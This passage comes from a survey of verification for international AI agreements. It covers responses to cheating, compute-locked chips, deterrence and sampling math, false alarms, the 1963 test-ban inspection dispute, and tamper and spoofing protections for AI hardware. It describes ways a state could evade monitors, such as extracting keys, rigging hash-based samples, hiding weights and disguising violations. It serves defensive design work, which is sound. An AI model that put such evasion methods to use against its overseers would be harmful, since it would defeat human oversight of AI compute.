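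In other cases the verifier detects cheating in time, but nobody can or will act. This is Iklé's problem, and it is most serious when the cheater is a great power. Economic sanctions are unlikely to stop a training run within 30 days, and an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a war. The third of Iklé's four responses, restoring the position the injured state would have had without the treaty, is more credible because it needs nobody's permission. The injured state could resume its own AI development, probably with many more chips than a hidden project. But it would start behind, and both states would be in the race that the treaty was meant to prevent.

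### The case for locked chips

Preventing cheating would remove the need to detect it in time. Ansari describes several ways of locking a chip so that it works only while its use complies with the rules. In one design, thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each controls circuitry that the chip needs. Every block holds an allowance of computation that runs down with use until a signed licence renews it. If the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its circuitry and the chip stops working properly. In another scheme, offline licensing, a chip slows to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. At that speed, the 145-day run on 100,000 chips would take almost 40 years.

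Such licences could help even if inspectors were slow. Suppose an international body renewed each chip's licence every 30 days, but only after confirming that the chip was still at its declared site. A state that removed 100,000 chips just after a renewal could complete about a fifth of the example run before the chips locked, even if no one had noticed they were gone. The licence period would need to be shorter if a state could divert more chips, because 500,000 chips could finish the whole run in 29 days.

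A licence that limits only the amount of computation would not stop a brief cyberattack that stayed within the allowance. The lock would have to recognise the attack as a forbidden job, and the cheater would try to disguise it. A lock also would not stop someone from running a trained model whose weights had been copied to unlocked hardware.

Much hardware would remain unlocked, because the millions of AI chips already in use were not built to be locked. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop locking mechanisms, and that these would take four more years to become sufficiently widespread. Until then, a treaty would have to rely on detection for most chips. Petrie and Aarne warned that a lock would also attract a stronger attack than a monitor would. If the attack succeeded and the other parties had not planned for the lock's failure,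 they would have little time to find another response.

The main objection to locks is political, because whoever issues the licences can switch off another country's AI data centres and disrupt any hospitals, banks or armed forces that depend on them. Ansari expects many states to reject a mechanism that gives one party this much leverage, and notes that the IAEA has no power to disable a nuclear plant remotely. A government could also misuse the locks against its own citizens or companies. Baker and colleagues urge caution about any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

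Shared control also needs a rule for what happens when the parties disagree. If every government must agree before a licence is renewed, either superpower can shut down the other's chips by refusing. If they must all agree before chips are disabled, a cheating government can veto its own punishment. A majority vote avoids both outcomes, but it can't settle a dispute in a treaty between two states, and a larger group might always vote with one side. Petrie and colleagues have suggested requiring approval from all or most of a chosen set of governments, but according to Ansari, nobody has yet implemented a detailed design.

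Ansari concludes that hardware in a treaty should aim to leave evidence of tampering, as IAEA safeguards do, and need not be impossible to defeat. That seems the better approach for a violation with a critical time of many months, because evidence is easier to obtain than perfect resistance and doesn't create a switch that someone could misuse. It is a poor approach for violations that take days. To stop those, a treaty would need locks, or rules that keep the dangerous models and chips out of the state's hands.

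### What recent drafts would do after detection

Most drafts combine the two goals. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification, four of which include kill-switches in the hardware. It also treats a power cut as the fallback when monitoring leaves doubts. Inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off, an idea from Article VII of the draft superintelligence agreement, and as a last resort the whole facility would close. An operator can cut the power to a data centre from a single point, so this response could be much faster than the 30 days in the example. However, a power cut works only at sites that the verifier already knows and can reach.

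The draft agreement provides for sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to deal with projects outside the monitored sites. If these measures fail, the coalition would disrupt the projects. The agreement's backers at MIRI think the United States and China together could bring most other countries into it, or hold back AI development in those that refused.

That threat is plausible against a smaller state but much weaker against the two leaders, who would be the first members of the agreement's Executive Council. If one of them cheated, the other would have to organise the response without its main partner, and might well conclude its only option was to leave the agreement. The draft supports independent verification by both countries, which would at least let each decide on its own evidence.

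Alexander expects any deal to break down eventually, so Plan A relies partly on finishing its work before then. He gives the example of New START, the US–Russian nuclear weapons treaty. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Plan A would use the period of cooperation to develop AI under supervision and solve its safety problems, with the aim of finishing within a decade or two. The project estimates that a hidden effort would need more than a decade to become decisive. If better algorithms reduced that to five years, the supervised work would also have to finish sooner.

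## How much checking deters a state that wants to stay hidden?

Inspections can expose a violation in time for others to respond. They can also deter a state from attempting one, even if the verifier would not catch every violation, as long as the state expects that it will probably lose more than it gains by cheating. Whether it expects this depends on what it has at stake, how many checks the verifier makes, and whether inspectors act on the alarms they receive.

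### The covert adversary

The idea of a covert adversary comes from cryptography. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied secure multiparty computation, in which parties who distrust each other compute a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their private inputs. Cryptographers had mostly designed for two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives, while a malicious one may do anything. Protection against the first kind was fast but weak, and protection against the second was usually too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell proposed an intermediate kind, the covert adversary, which will cheat in any way it can but does not want to be caught. They thought this described many commercial, political and diplomatic relationships.

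Cheating can succeed under their protocols, but a cheater always runs a minimum risk of being caught, set by the deterrence factor ε, a number between 0 and 1. If a strategy has a probability p of cheating successfully, the honest parties will catch the cheater with a probability of at least ε × p. The guarantee has to depend on p because an adversary may cheat only occasionally, and a party that behaves honestly 99% of the time can be caught at most 1% of the time.

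One protocol provides a moderate deterrent with little extra work. One party prepares three scrambled copies of the program that will compute the result. The other party picks two at random, opens them to check that they are correct, and runs the third. A cheater who corrupts one copy escapes only if that copy is left unopened, which is a one-in-three chance. A cheater can also exploit the way the parties enter their data, which lowers the deterrence factor (the chance of being caught) to one half. With ten copies and a similar increase in the protection of the inputs, the factor rises to about 0.9.

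Researchers who apply this model to AI treaties argue that it reverses the usual advantage of attackers over defenders. A hacker who doesn't mind discovery can keep trying until one attempt works, but a state that must stay hidden has to evade every check, so the verifier can combine several imperfect checks instead of building one perfect barrier. If each monthly inspection had only a 5% independent chance of exposing a secret project, a year of inspections would have about a 46% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.95¹²).

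That figure assumes that inspection results are independent of each other. A state that has practised on a replica of the monitoring equipment may have found a trick that works every month, which would keep its overall risk of being caught near 5% however long the project lasts. Varying a check therefore adds much more deterrence than repeating it.

### The deterrence threshold

A short calculation gives the detection probability that a treaty needs. Let G be what the state gains if it cheats undetected, L what it loses if the verifier catches it, and p the probability that the verifier does. Count the value of compliance as zero. Cheating then stops paying when

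(1 − p)G − pL < 0, which means p > G/(G + L).

If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is 20%. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a game-theoretic study of inspections, applies the same test to formal agreements. It counts a violation as deterred when the inspected party expects a lower payoff from illegal behaviour than from legal behaviour.

| Loss if caught, compared with the gain | Detection probability needed |
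|---|---|
| One quarter | 80% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Four times | 20% |
| Nine times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |

The same inspections can therefore deter one violation and fail to deter another. A state might gain little from one unreported training run of moderate size, but a government that expected AI to bring it lasting dominance could think that gain far outweighed any sanctions. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, allows that if a large enough lead in AI gave a durable and decisive advantage, the leading state would have no incentive to accept monitoring at all.

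The formula also assumes that a cheater loses its gain when the verifier catches it. A state that has already copied the finished model may keep the gain despite the penalty. Checking then deters cheating only when G − pL < 0, or p > G/L. With a loss four times the gain, the required detection probability rises from 20% to 25%. If the loss is no larger than the gain, even certain detection will not deter cheating. Aumann and Lindell made a similar distinction. Under the strictest version of their definition, a cheater learns nothing when the others detect it. They compare the weaker version to letting a captured bank robber keep the money.

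Deterrence depends on the state's own estimate of p, the probability of detection. Secret methods, however effective, don't deter a state that doesn't suspect they exist, so a verifier has reason to publicise how much it checks while concealing which checks come next. A government that has decided to leave the treaty openly no longer cares about p.

### What random checks can establish

A large data centre runs far too many jobs for a verifier to examine them all, so it has to take samples. Suppose that a fraction f of the recorded jobs break the rules, and the verifier examines n jobs chosen at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an innocent job. The probability that all n do so is (1 − f)ⁿ, so

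detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of jobs are violations, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Conversely, if 300 random checks find none, the verifier can be 95% confident that violations make up no more than about 1% of jobs, because the checks would probably have caught one if the share were larger. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of checks, so 3,000 clean checks would lower it to about 0.1%.

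| Random checks | Bound on the share of violations if all are clean (95% confidence) | Chance of detection if 1% of jobs are violations | Chance of detection if 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The formula does not include the total number of jobs, so 300 checks are as informative about a billion jobs as about a million. Deterring violations takes even fewer checks than detecting them with confidence. Reaching the 20% threshold takes only 23 checks when 1% of jobs are violations, and 224 when 0.1% are.

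These results hold only if the prover cannot predict or influence which records are sampled. Baker and colleagues give the example of a prover that is allowed to save storage by keeping only records whose hashes fall within a certain range. Even though hashes look random, the prover could rig the sample by making tiny changes to a record until its hash came out as desired. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier instead choose from a list of hashes. If the verifier chooses while the work is still running, the prover may adjust its later work to suit the choice, so it is safer to choose after the prover has committed to all the records.

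The records must also be complete, since a sample cannot include a job that was never recorded or whose record the prover has deleted. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data from an AI service would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it, but some customers do not want companies to keep their data. One proposal from Baker and colleagues is to delete records after a short period, perhaps days, if nothing looks wrong. That would protect customers' privacy, but the verifier could not later re-examine the deleted records with better methods.

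Finally, a check may examine a violation without detecting it. If a check detects a violation it examines with probability s, the fraction f in the formula shrinks to s × f. If the disguise is perfect, s is zero and no number of checks is enough. Suppose 1% of jobs are violations, but the cheater disguises them so well that checks detect only one in ten of those they examine. The chance that 300 checks will detect at least one violation then drops from 95% to 26%.

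Even when all these conditions hold, a few harmful violations can go undetected. Suppose an AI service handles 10 billion requests a day. A bound of 0.1% would still allow 10 million forbidden requests. If a state needed only 1,000 requests to prepare a cyberattack, 3,000 random checks would have a 0.03% chance of including one of them. The verifier could sample the riskier kinds of job more heavily, but it would need a way to identify them.

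Large training runs are much easier to catch this way if the verifier samples hours of chip time rather than individual jobs. A secret run on 10,000 of a data centre's 100,000 chips takes up 10% of the chip time, and 29 random checks would find it with a probability of 95%. The bound on hidden chip time has to be tighter when a country has more chips. In a country with 10 million chips, 300 clean checks would be too few, because they give a bound of about 1%, or 100,000 chips, which is enough to finish the previous section's example run in 145 days. About 3,000 clean checks might be enough, because they lower the bound to 0.1%, or 10,000 chips, which would need about four years to finish the run.

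### When inspectors ignore their alarms

The argument so far treats every alarm as proof of cheating, but critics of the covert-adversary approach to treaties object that real detectors also flag honest work. The problem is worst for rules that require judgement. A program can check a model against an approved list and get a clear answer, but an AI inspector that has to decide whether a conversation amounts to weapons research will make mistakes. If most alarms turn out to be false, the verifier will learn to dismiss them. A cheater then no longer needs to avoid triggering an alarm, because it can make its violation resemble the usual errors and rely on the verifier to ignore it.

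Suppose a detector flags 90% of violations, but inspectors dismiss 80% of alarms without investigating. The chance that a violation leads to an investigation is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. This is below the 20% threshold, so a state facing a loss four times its gain would do better to cheat. A more sensitive detector would hardly help, because even a perfect one would raise the chance only to 20%. To deter the state with the existing detector, inspectors would have to investigate more than 22% of alarms.

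Whether inspectors could follow up 22% of alarms depends on how many alarms there are. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, monitored the electric current of one AI chip and got one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour. If each investigation took an inspector one hour, following up 22% would occupy about 2,500 inspectors at all times.

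This is only a first approximation, because one alarm on one chip is weak evidence of the true rate. The chip was also idle when the alarm came, as it was for almost all of the 8.8 hours. It spent less than half an hour generating text, with no alarms, and Kimpson calculates that so short a test is compatible with up to 6.3 alarms an hour. For 100,000 busy chips, that would be 630,000 alarms an hour. The rate could also be much lower than the first approximation, because the verifier could adjust the detector or count simultaneous alarms on neighbouring chips as one. But even a rate a thousand times lower than that approximation would mean more than 270 alarms a day.

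Punishing every alarm would weaken the incentive to comply, because honest states would sometimes be punished too. If an honest state faces a probability q of wrongful punishment, the expected value of complying falls from zero to −qL, where L is the loss from punishment. The detection probability needed to deter cheating then becomes (G + qL)/(G + L), where G is the gain from undetected cheating. If L is four times G and q is 10%, this threshold rises from 20% to 28%.

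Aumann and Lindell's definition of security requires that a protocol have only a negligible chance of naming an honest party as a cheater. Otherwise, a real cheater could blame a malfunction. No sensor in a data centre comes close to that standard, so their guarantees do not automatically carry over to a treaty.

Aumann and Lindell's treatment of crashes is easier to apply to a treaty. In the basic version of their model, a party that stops partway through the protocol may count as a cheater, even though honest computers sometimes crash. They argue that an honest party can save its progress to disk and resume, so an irreversible crash at the critical moment would look highly suspicious. A treaty could similarly require backups for the monitoring equipment and treat an unexplained gap in the records as a failed check.

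### From an alarm to an accusation

The main reply to the critics is that an alarm should only start an investigation. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which obliges inspectors to look for an explanation but does not by itself mean the state has broken the agreement. The verifier then needs an easy way to identify most of the alarms that have innocent causes.

One way is to combine independent signals. Suppose a current sensor produces 11,400 false alarms an hour, and the verifier checks each one against a record of network traffic and a re-run of the declared job. If each check wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, the traffic record reduces them to 114 an hour and the re-run to about one. If each of the three methods catches 90% of real violations, all three will agree on 0.9³, or 73%, of them. The inspectors could then investigate every remaining alarm,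 and the chance of detection would be well above the 18% they achieved by ignoring most alarms. Much of this benefit disappears if the methods fail together. A power supply fault might disturb several instruments at once, and a good disguise might defeat more than one method.

The parties can also test the system for typical faults before they rely on it. Baker and colleagues list the reasons re-running an AI model might not reproduce its original output. The software may use random numbers, the model may handle a request differently depending on which others it processes at the same time, and chips may round differently when they add numbers in a different order. For each cause they propose a remedy, such as recording the random numbers or re-running the whole group of requests together.

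Memory errors in the hardware could still cause a mismatch, but they are rare. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, one that found up to one error per billion device-hours and another that found up to thirty. Even at the higher rate, 100,000 devices would have about one error every two weeks, and repeating the calculation would usually resolve the mismatch. A mismatch that persisted would be strong evidence that the declaration was false. Exact repetition is harder for training than for running a finished model, because every program and chip in a large cluster has to behave the same way each time.

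Testing would also give the parties an expected number of alarms. If a data centre normally produced 270,000 a day, and each occurred independently, chance would typically move the daily total by about 500. An extra 2,700 alarms, or 1%, would stand out even if inspectors could not tell which ones were genuine. Such a rise would justify a closer look but not prove cheating, since a software update might have the same effect. Aumann and Lindell give the example of a player who makes a coin come up 1 twice as often as 0, which is suspicious over many tosses even though no single toss is evidence of wrongdoing.

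For evidence that remains ambiguous, Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe steps:

- Clarification: the verifier asks the prover to explain, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
- Focused investigation: inspectors take more samples from the suspicious site or interview more of its staff.
- More intrusive checks: the compliance tests reveal more information than usual, or people inspect declarations that only programs had examined before. The prover's own employees would go first, and the verifier might eventually read the code itself.
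- Precautionary pause: in an extreme case, the prover switches off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.
- Partial penalties: the other parties impose part of the punishment, or impose it with some probability, so that a state cannot build a serious violation out of many doubtful ones.

Focused investigations take up the prover's time and money, which gives an honest state a reason to keep its equipment in good order. Partial penalties raise the detection probability needed to deter cheating. If the full penalty is four times the gain from cheating, a quarter of it only equals the gain, and the required probability rises from 20% to 50%. Punishing on weaker evidence therefore deters only if it catches many more violations.

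The sequence also matters to the prover, because a hostile verifier could use a false alarm as a pretext for reading secret code. The parties would therefore have to agree beforehand what evidence justifies each step. They would also have to agree how long each step may take, because even a fair investigation would come too late if it outlasted the critical time.

Other governments may also need convincing before they join in a punishment. *Calling Out Cheaters* addresses a similar problem in cryptography. In the basic covert model, an honest party that catches a cheater can't prove it to a judge. In the extended model, the honest party gets a certificate that it can publish without revealing its own secrets. A dishonest party can't forge one to frame somebody else. A treaty could approximate this by having both sides sign records when they are made, so that neither can later disown them.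 But such a certificate could prove only that a record and a declaration disagree, and governments would still have to judge whether the cause was fraud or error.

### The 1963 dispute over inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on how many inspections would be enough. From 1958 to 1963, they and Britain negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect the tremor from an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake. Inspectors could have visited the site to look for evidence, but the Soviet government saw such visits as an opportunity for spying.

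In 1960 the United States proposed inspecting about 30% of unidentified tremors, or some twenty a year in the Soviet Union. US officials thought this would be enough to deter cheating on a test ban, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). That August the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, but it withdrew the offer in November 1961, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. By early 1963 it was again offering three, while the United States was asking for seven.

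According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), the US negotiator William Foster expected 40 or 50 suspicious tremors a year in the Soviet Union and thought intelligence might explain as many as half. Suppose 25 remained and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have had a 12% chance of reaching it, and seven would have had a 28% chance. If deterrence required at least a 20% chance, seven inspections would have deterred a single test, but three would not have.

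A series of tests would have been much harder to hide. The same memorandum mentions an estimate that a new type of bomb would need six or eight tests to become a weapon of even limited effectiveness. If six of the 25 tremors were tests, three inspections would have had a 58% chance of reaching at least one of them, and seven about a 90% chance. Foster's staff, without this calculation, similarly concluded that the Soviets could probably get away with one small test or perhaps a few, but that a meaningful series could be discovered.

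On these assumptions, the difference between three and seven inspections mattered mainly for isolated tests. The figures are a best case for the inspectors, because they are based on a team always finding proof when sent to the right place. If it succeeded only half the time, seven inspections would have had a 14% chance of exposing a single test, which is below the threshold.

Neither government derived its number from such a calculation. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. This made compromise awkward, because each concession cast doubt on the previous figure. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records that in January 1963 the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko argued that the American quota could never have had any foundation, since Washington had already halved it.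 The treaty the three governments signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

The technical estimates behind the dispute were also badly wrong. When experts first met in Geneva in 1958, they had data from only one contained underground explosion. In 1959 a US Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton test. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s the true number was clearly about zero. Monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963 by the end of that decade, but by then the chance of a complete ban had passed. In the three decades after the talks failed, governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

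Estimates of the false-alarm rate for AI monitoring rest on about as little evidence as seismology had in 1958, and they could be too high or too low. Seismology improved because the US government raised its funding from about $0.7 million a year to roughly the $18 million that an expert panel had recommended. Trials in working data centres could likewise improve the estimates for AI monitoring by measuring how often honest work sets off an alarm, before negotiators commit to a number of inspections.

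## Which guarantees against tampering and spoofing are treated as necessary?

All these sampling calculations assume that the records are genuine. A state that could forge its chips' signed statements would pass any number of checks. Proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore require protection against both tampering and spoofing. Tampering changes a device, for example by replacing its firmware or extracting its key. Spoofing makes a device's report false, sometimes without anyone touching the device. For example, a working power meter will give a misleading reading if the state moves half the chips to another cable.

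### Four terms for tamper protection

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, define four terms that other writers often use loosely:

- Tamper-resistant: tampering costs more than some attackers can afford, but not all. A good bicycle lock stops a thief with hand tools but not one with an angle grinder.
- Tamper-evident: tampering is possible but leaves a trace that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply. The button on a jam jar's lid pops up once someone has opened the jar.
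- Tamper-responsive (O'Gara and colleagues write "tamper-respondent"): the device detects tampering and reacts, usually by erasing its keys. Some cash boxes stain the banknotes with ink if a robber forces them open.
- Tamper-proof: tampering is beyond the skills and budget of every relevant attacker. A bank vault is tamper-proof if the only attacker is a child with a screwdriver.

If a state might attack an enclosure, it therefore counts only as tamper-resistant, even if no company could defeat it. One device can also fit several of the terms. For example, a device that erases its keys when someone opens it can no longer sign statements, and the missing statements alert the verifier.

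Tamper evidence is the only one of the four guarantees that has no effect until a person checks for it. The trace of tampering must therefore last until the inspector arrives, and the attacker must not be able to repair it first.

### Four guarantees against spoofing

A verifier also needs assurance that each report comes from the right device, is fresh and describes what happened, and that nothing is missing.

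The device key is meant to show which chip signed a report. O'Gara and colleagues would keep the matching public keys in a registry. A stolen key defeats this check. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a chip that proves its location by responding quickly to messages from nearby servers. Anyone who had extracted its key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Even without stealing a key, a state could build a cluster in which only some chips log their work. These compliant chips would sign true statements while the others exchanged data without recording it. As one remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest that each compliant chip check that its neighbours hold a certificate signed by the verifier.

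The verifier's nonce shows that a signed statement is fresh, but messages to the chip need similar protection. If a chip needs a licence to run, its owner might try to reuse the licence or copy it to a second chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences that each carry a serial number and the identity of one chip, which lets the chip reject old licences and those issued for other chips. A nonce shows that a statement was signed recently, but not when the work it describes was done. Establishing that requires a reliable clock, and Petrie and Aarne include accurate timekeeping among their design goals for flexHEG devices.

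The hardest guarantee to provide is that the report describes what the chip actually did. A signature shows who signed a statement, but a secure chip will sign a false statement if someone feeds it false data. In the scheme Baker and colleagues outline, the prover labels the parts of memory that hold the model's weights and the training data. The monitoring software cannot rely on those labels alone, because the prover might hide a forbidden model's weights in output that looks harmless. The software has to examine the code and data, or sign a log that the verifier can test later. Doing this when the prover has deliberately obscured its program is still an open problem.

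A chip can count its signed statements to show that none are missing, as described earlier. The verifier can also add up the computing time they cover. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If its statements account for only 6.48 million, the state would have to show that the other 720,000, enough to run 1,000 chips all month, went unused.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes limiting what a secret job could send out. All traffic would pass through a device controlled by the verifier, which would record commitments to it. The prover would then have to show that randomly chosen outputs closely match what a permitted computation would produce. A closer match leaves less room to smuggle out other results. Neither method covers chips unknown to the verifier.

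### How much protection do the proposals require?

Tamper evidence is the usual minimum for monitoring declared chips. Baker and colleagues require secure boot to be at least tamper-evident, against both physical and digital interference, so that a state cannot disable it undetected. The simplest interference would be to switch secure boot off, which many chips allow. Unless the chips are also tamper-proof, inspectors must examine a random sample of them. Baker and colleagues suggest similar protection for network taps and sensors, preferably with tamper-proofing as well.

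Petrie and Aarne also consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verification, because a state could not tamper with many devices undetected. If a state has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, 300 random inspections have up to a 95% chance of finding one, but if it has altered only one chip, the chance is at most 0.3%. The rest of the system therefore has to ensure that one compromised chip is of little use. Adding up chip-hours would help, because a state could not credibly attribute the work of a thousand chips to one.

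Evidence of tampering is not enough if the hardware itself has to stop a violation. Baker and colleagues require tamper-proofing only for compliance-locked chips and servers, which block forbidden work. These locks are meant to make chips useless in hidden data centres, where inspectors cannot check seals. Petrie and Aarne apply similar reasoning to promises about future use. A state that openly broke its enclosures would leave plenty of evidence but still have working chips, so the enclosure must permanently disable the chip before an attacker can bypass the checks or extract the keys.

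The overview volume of the flexHEG project sets a higher standard. Petrie and colleagues want the device to do the job of an inspector that all the major powers would trust, because they think such an institution would be extremely hard to create. The enclosure would resist states and wipe its secrets if anyone tried to open it. It could also destroy the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. They would separate this mechanism from the checking processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A treaty that required only monitoring might not need such a strong enclosure, because Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence for that purpose.

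Ansari says that defeating the hardware should cost companies and non-state groups more than obeying the rules. For states, Ansari requires only that an attack leave evidence. An inspector might notice the damage, a laboratory might find it by cutting a chip open, or the chip might no longer match its entry in a register.

O'Gara and colleagues doubt that any single protection will be reliable enough and recommend defence in depth, in which an attacker has to get past several protections. If these can trigger one another, the attacker cannot study them separately. They also propose regular audits against standards modelled on the US government's Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). One of the US standards, FIPS 140, grades cryptographic devices on four levels. They suggest adapting the top two levels to AI hardware and adding tests for side channels, such as power consumption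 that reveals a chip's secrets.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, has the least confidence in protective hardware. The proposed system should take weeks or months to deploy, so it cannot wait for better enclosures. Cankaya also doubts that anyone can guarantee tamper protection against a state whose full capabilities are unknown. Seals and device keys would provide extra layers of defence, but cameras, sensors or guards would also watch the equipment continuously. They would record who entered the data centre and which devices each visitor handled, and would monitor the cables of the network taps and the outer perimeter. Inspectors would check any seals at random.

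| Agenda | Required guarantee | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues: monitoring | Tamper-evident secure boot and monitoring devices, with random inspections | Inspectors can reach declared chips |
| Baker and colleagues: locked hardware | Tamper-proofing | The chips may be at a hidden site |
| Petrie and Aarne: verification | Tamper-evident enclosure | The state wants to avoid detection |
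| Petrie and Aarne: promises about future use | Permanent disablement in response to tampering | The state may break the rules openly |
| Petrie and colleagues | Tamper-proof enclosure that resists states and wipes its secrets | The major powers lack an inspector they all trust |
| Ansari | Circumvention that costs weaker attackers more than compliance and leaves evidence if a state attempts it | States can break individual chips, but not thousands economically |
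| O'Gara and colleagues | Several layers of protection, audited against FIPS-inspired standards | Owners have strong motives to tamper, and any single protection may fail |
| Cankaya | Continuous physical monitoring, with seals and keys as extra layers | Nobody knows everything a state attacker can do |

### Trading inspection for hardware strength

Hardware has to withstand more when a scheme gives people less access. Cankaya's system has guards or cameras around the equipment, so it may still work if a seal is weak. A locked chip in a secret data centre has to withstand everything the state can do to it for as long as the treaty lasts.

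Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often replace technical mechanisms that are not ready, and compare two ways to locate AI chips. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Alternatively, chips could report their own locations. Self-reporting would keep foreign inspectors out and might reveal only each chip's approximate position, but it would require new or modified chips that could protect their keys from the chips' owner.

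Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Connections would be fast within a group, but those between groups would be only fast enough to carry the text that a finished model produces, and too slow for efficient training across many groups. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but would not have to see any code, and the limits would require only minor changes to existing technology.

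Giving inspectors physical access reduces the need for strong enclosures much more than the need for accurate records. An inspector can see that a seal is intact and that a server is where the state said it was, but the server looks the same whether or not it is training a forbidden model. To find out what it computed, the verifier still needs logs, measurements or repeated calculations.

Inspections also cannot replace every other safeguard, because a broken seal may go unnoticed until the next visit. Cameras shorten the delay if someone is watching them. A tamper-responsive device can react immediately with nobody present, but a false alarm could disable an honest owner's chip.

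Both inspections and sealed enclosures create problems for the prover. Inspectors might steal secrets, so the host state's representatives accompany nuclear inspectors throughout their visits. Sealed enclosures keep inspectors from touching the chips, but they may also keep the owner's technicians from repairing faulty hardware, as O'Gara and colleagues point out.

### Requirements that remain unmet

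In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Physical inspection was already deployable. The following were in the "requires R&D" category, which means that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype:

- counters on the chip that measure how much computation it has done
- confidential computing that can reliably attest to AI work
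- cryptographic proof that a developer trained a model as declared
- claims verified by flexHEG devices
- remote attestation that withstands a state with physical access
- off-switches, remote disablement and licences enforced by the hardware.

Ansari gave a rating of "speculative" to a system in which several governments must jointly approve a training run. Nobody had manufactured the leading designs for flexHEGs and off-switches or tested them against physical attack. The ratings are Ansari's own assessment of published work, so companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

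Baker and colleagues list several of the same gaps and add the lack of thoroughly vetted designs for secure boot and tamper-proof server enclosures. They found that most of these problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. The dedicated funding they identified was $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025.

Existing tamper protection does not transfer easily to AI chips. Much of the research that O'Gara and colleagues reviewed concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to let out heat without giving an attacker a way in. O'Gara and colleagues also recommend audits, but these would need a standard for tamper protection suited to AI chips, and Petrie and colleagues could not find one.

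Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a major expansion of data centres. They estimated that protections built into the chips would displace unprotected hardware at the frontier of AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began serious work. A manufacturer that started in January 2027 would therefore finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding devices to existing chips would be faster, but the devices would be easier to detach.

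Cankaya's system avoids much of this delay by using existing components and watching them. But the working draft assumes that the equipment is genuine and correctly installed, and does not yet specify how to protect it during manufacture, delivery and construction. Cameras in the data centre would not reveal that someone had altered a device before it arrived.

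## What can seals and tamper-responsive enclosures guarantee?

Guards and cameras need staff for as long as a treaty lasts, so most verification proposals also put the chips behind a tamper-evident seal or inside a tamper-responsive enclosure. Manufacturers have sold such enclosures for decades to protect cryptographic keys. AI servers are much harder to enclose, and the attacker may be the state that owns them.

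### Meshes and key erasure

A typical tamper-responsive enclosure has a mesh, a thin conductive track that zigzags through the walls on every side of the device. The lines are so close together that a drill is likely to cut one. A circuit inside continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance or its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage). If the reading leaves its normal range, the circuit erases the device key and any other secrets within milliseconds. The attacker is left with encrypted data and a device that can no longer sign attestations.

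An attacker might try to disable the circuit before touching the mesh. Petrie and Aarne therefore also list sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage disturbances and sudden changes in temperature. They suggest distributing the sensors and letting each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot succeed by disabling a single part. Another design sends radio waves through the enclosure and monitors their reflections, which change when an object enters. Researchers have tested the prototype only with metal probes, so it may not detect other materials.

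Tamper sensors need constant power, because an attacker could otherwise disable them by unplugging the device. A battery can keep them running, but it has to last through delivery, storage and power cuts.

Erasing the keys does not stop the chip from computing. To disable an existing chip, designers could add a capacitor that releases a destructive surge of voltage. They could also build new chips with thousands of antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. Closing enough of them would make the chip useless. A more drastic option is to destroy the chip physically. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reports mixed results from tests of this idea, and any such device would raise safety problems and need permits.

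### Covers that contain their own key

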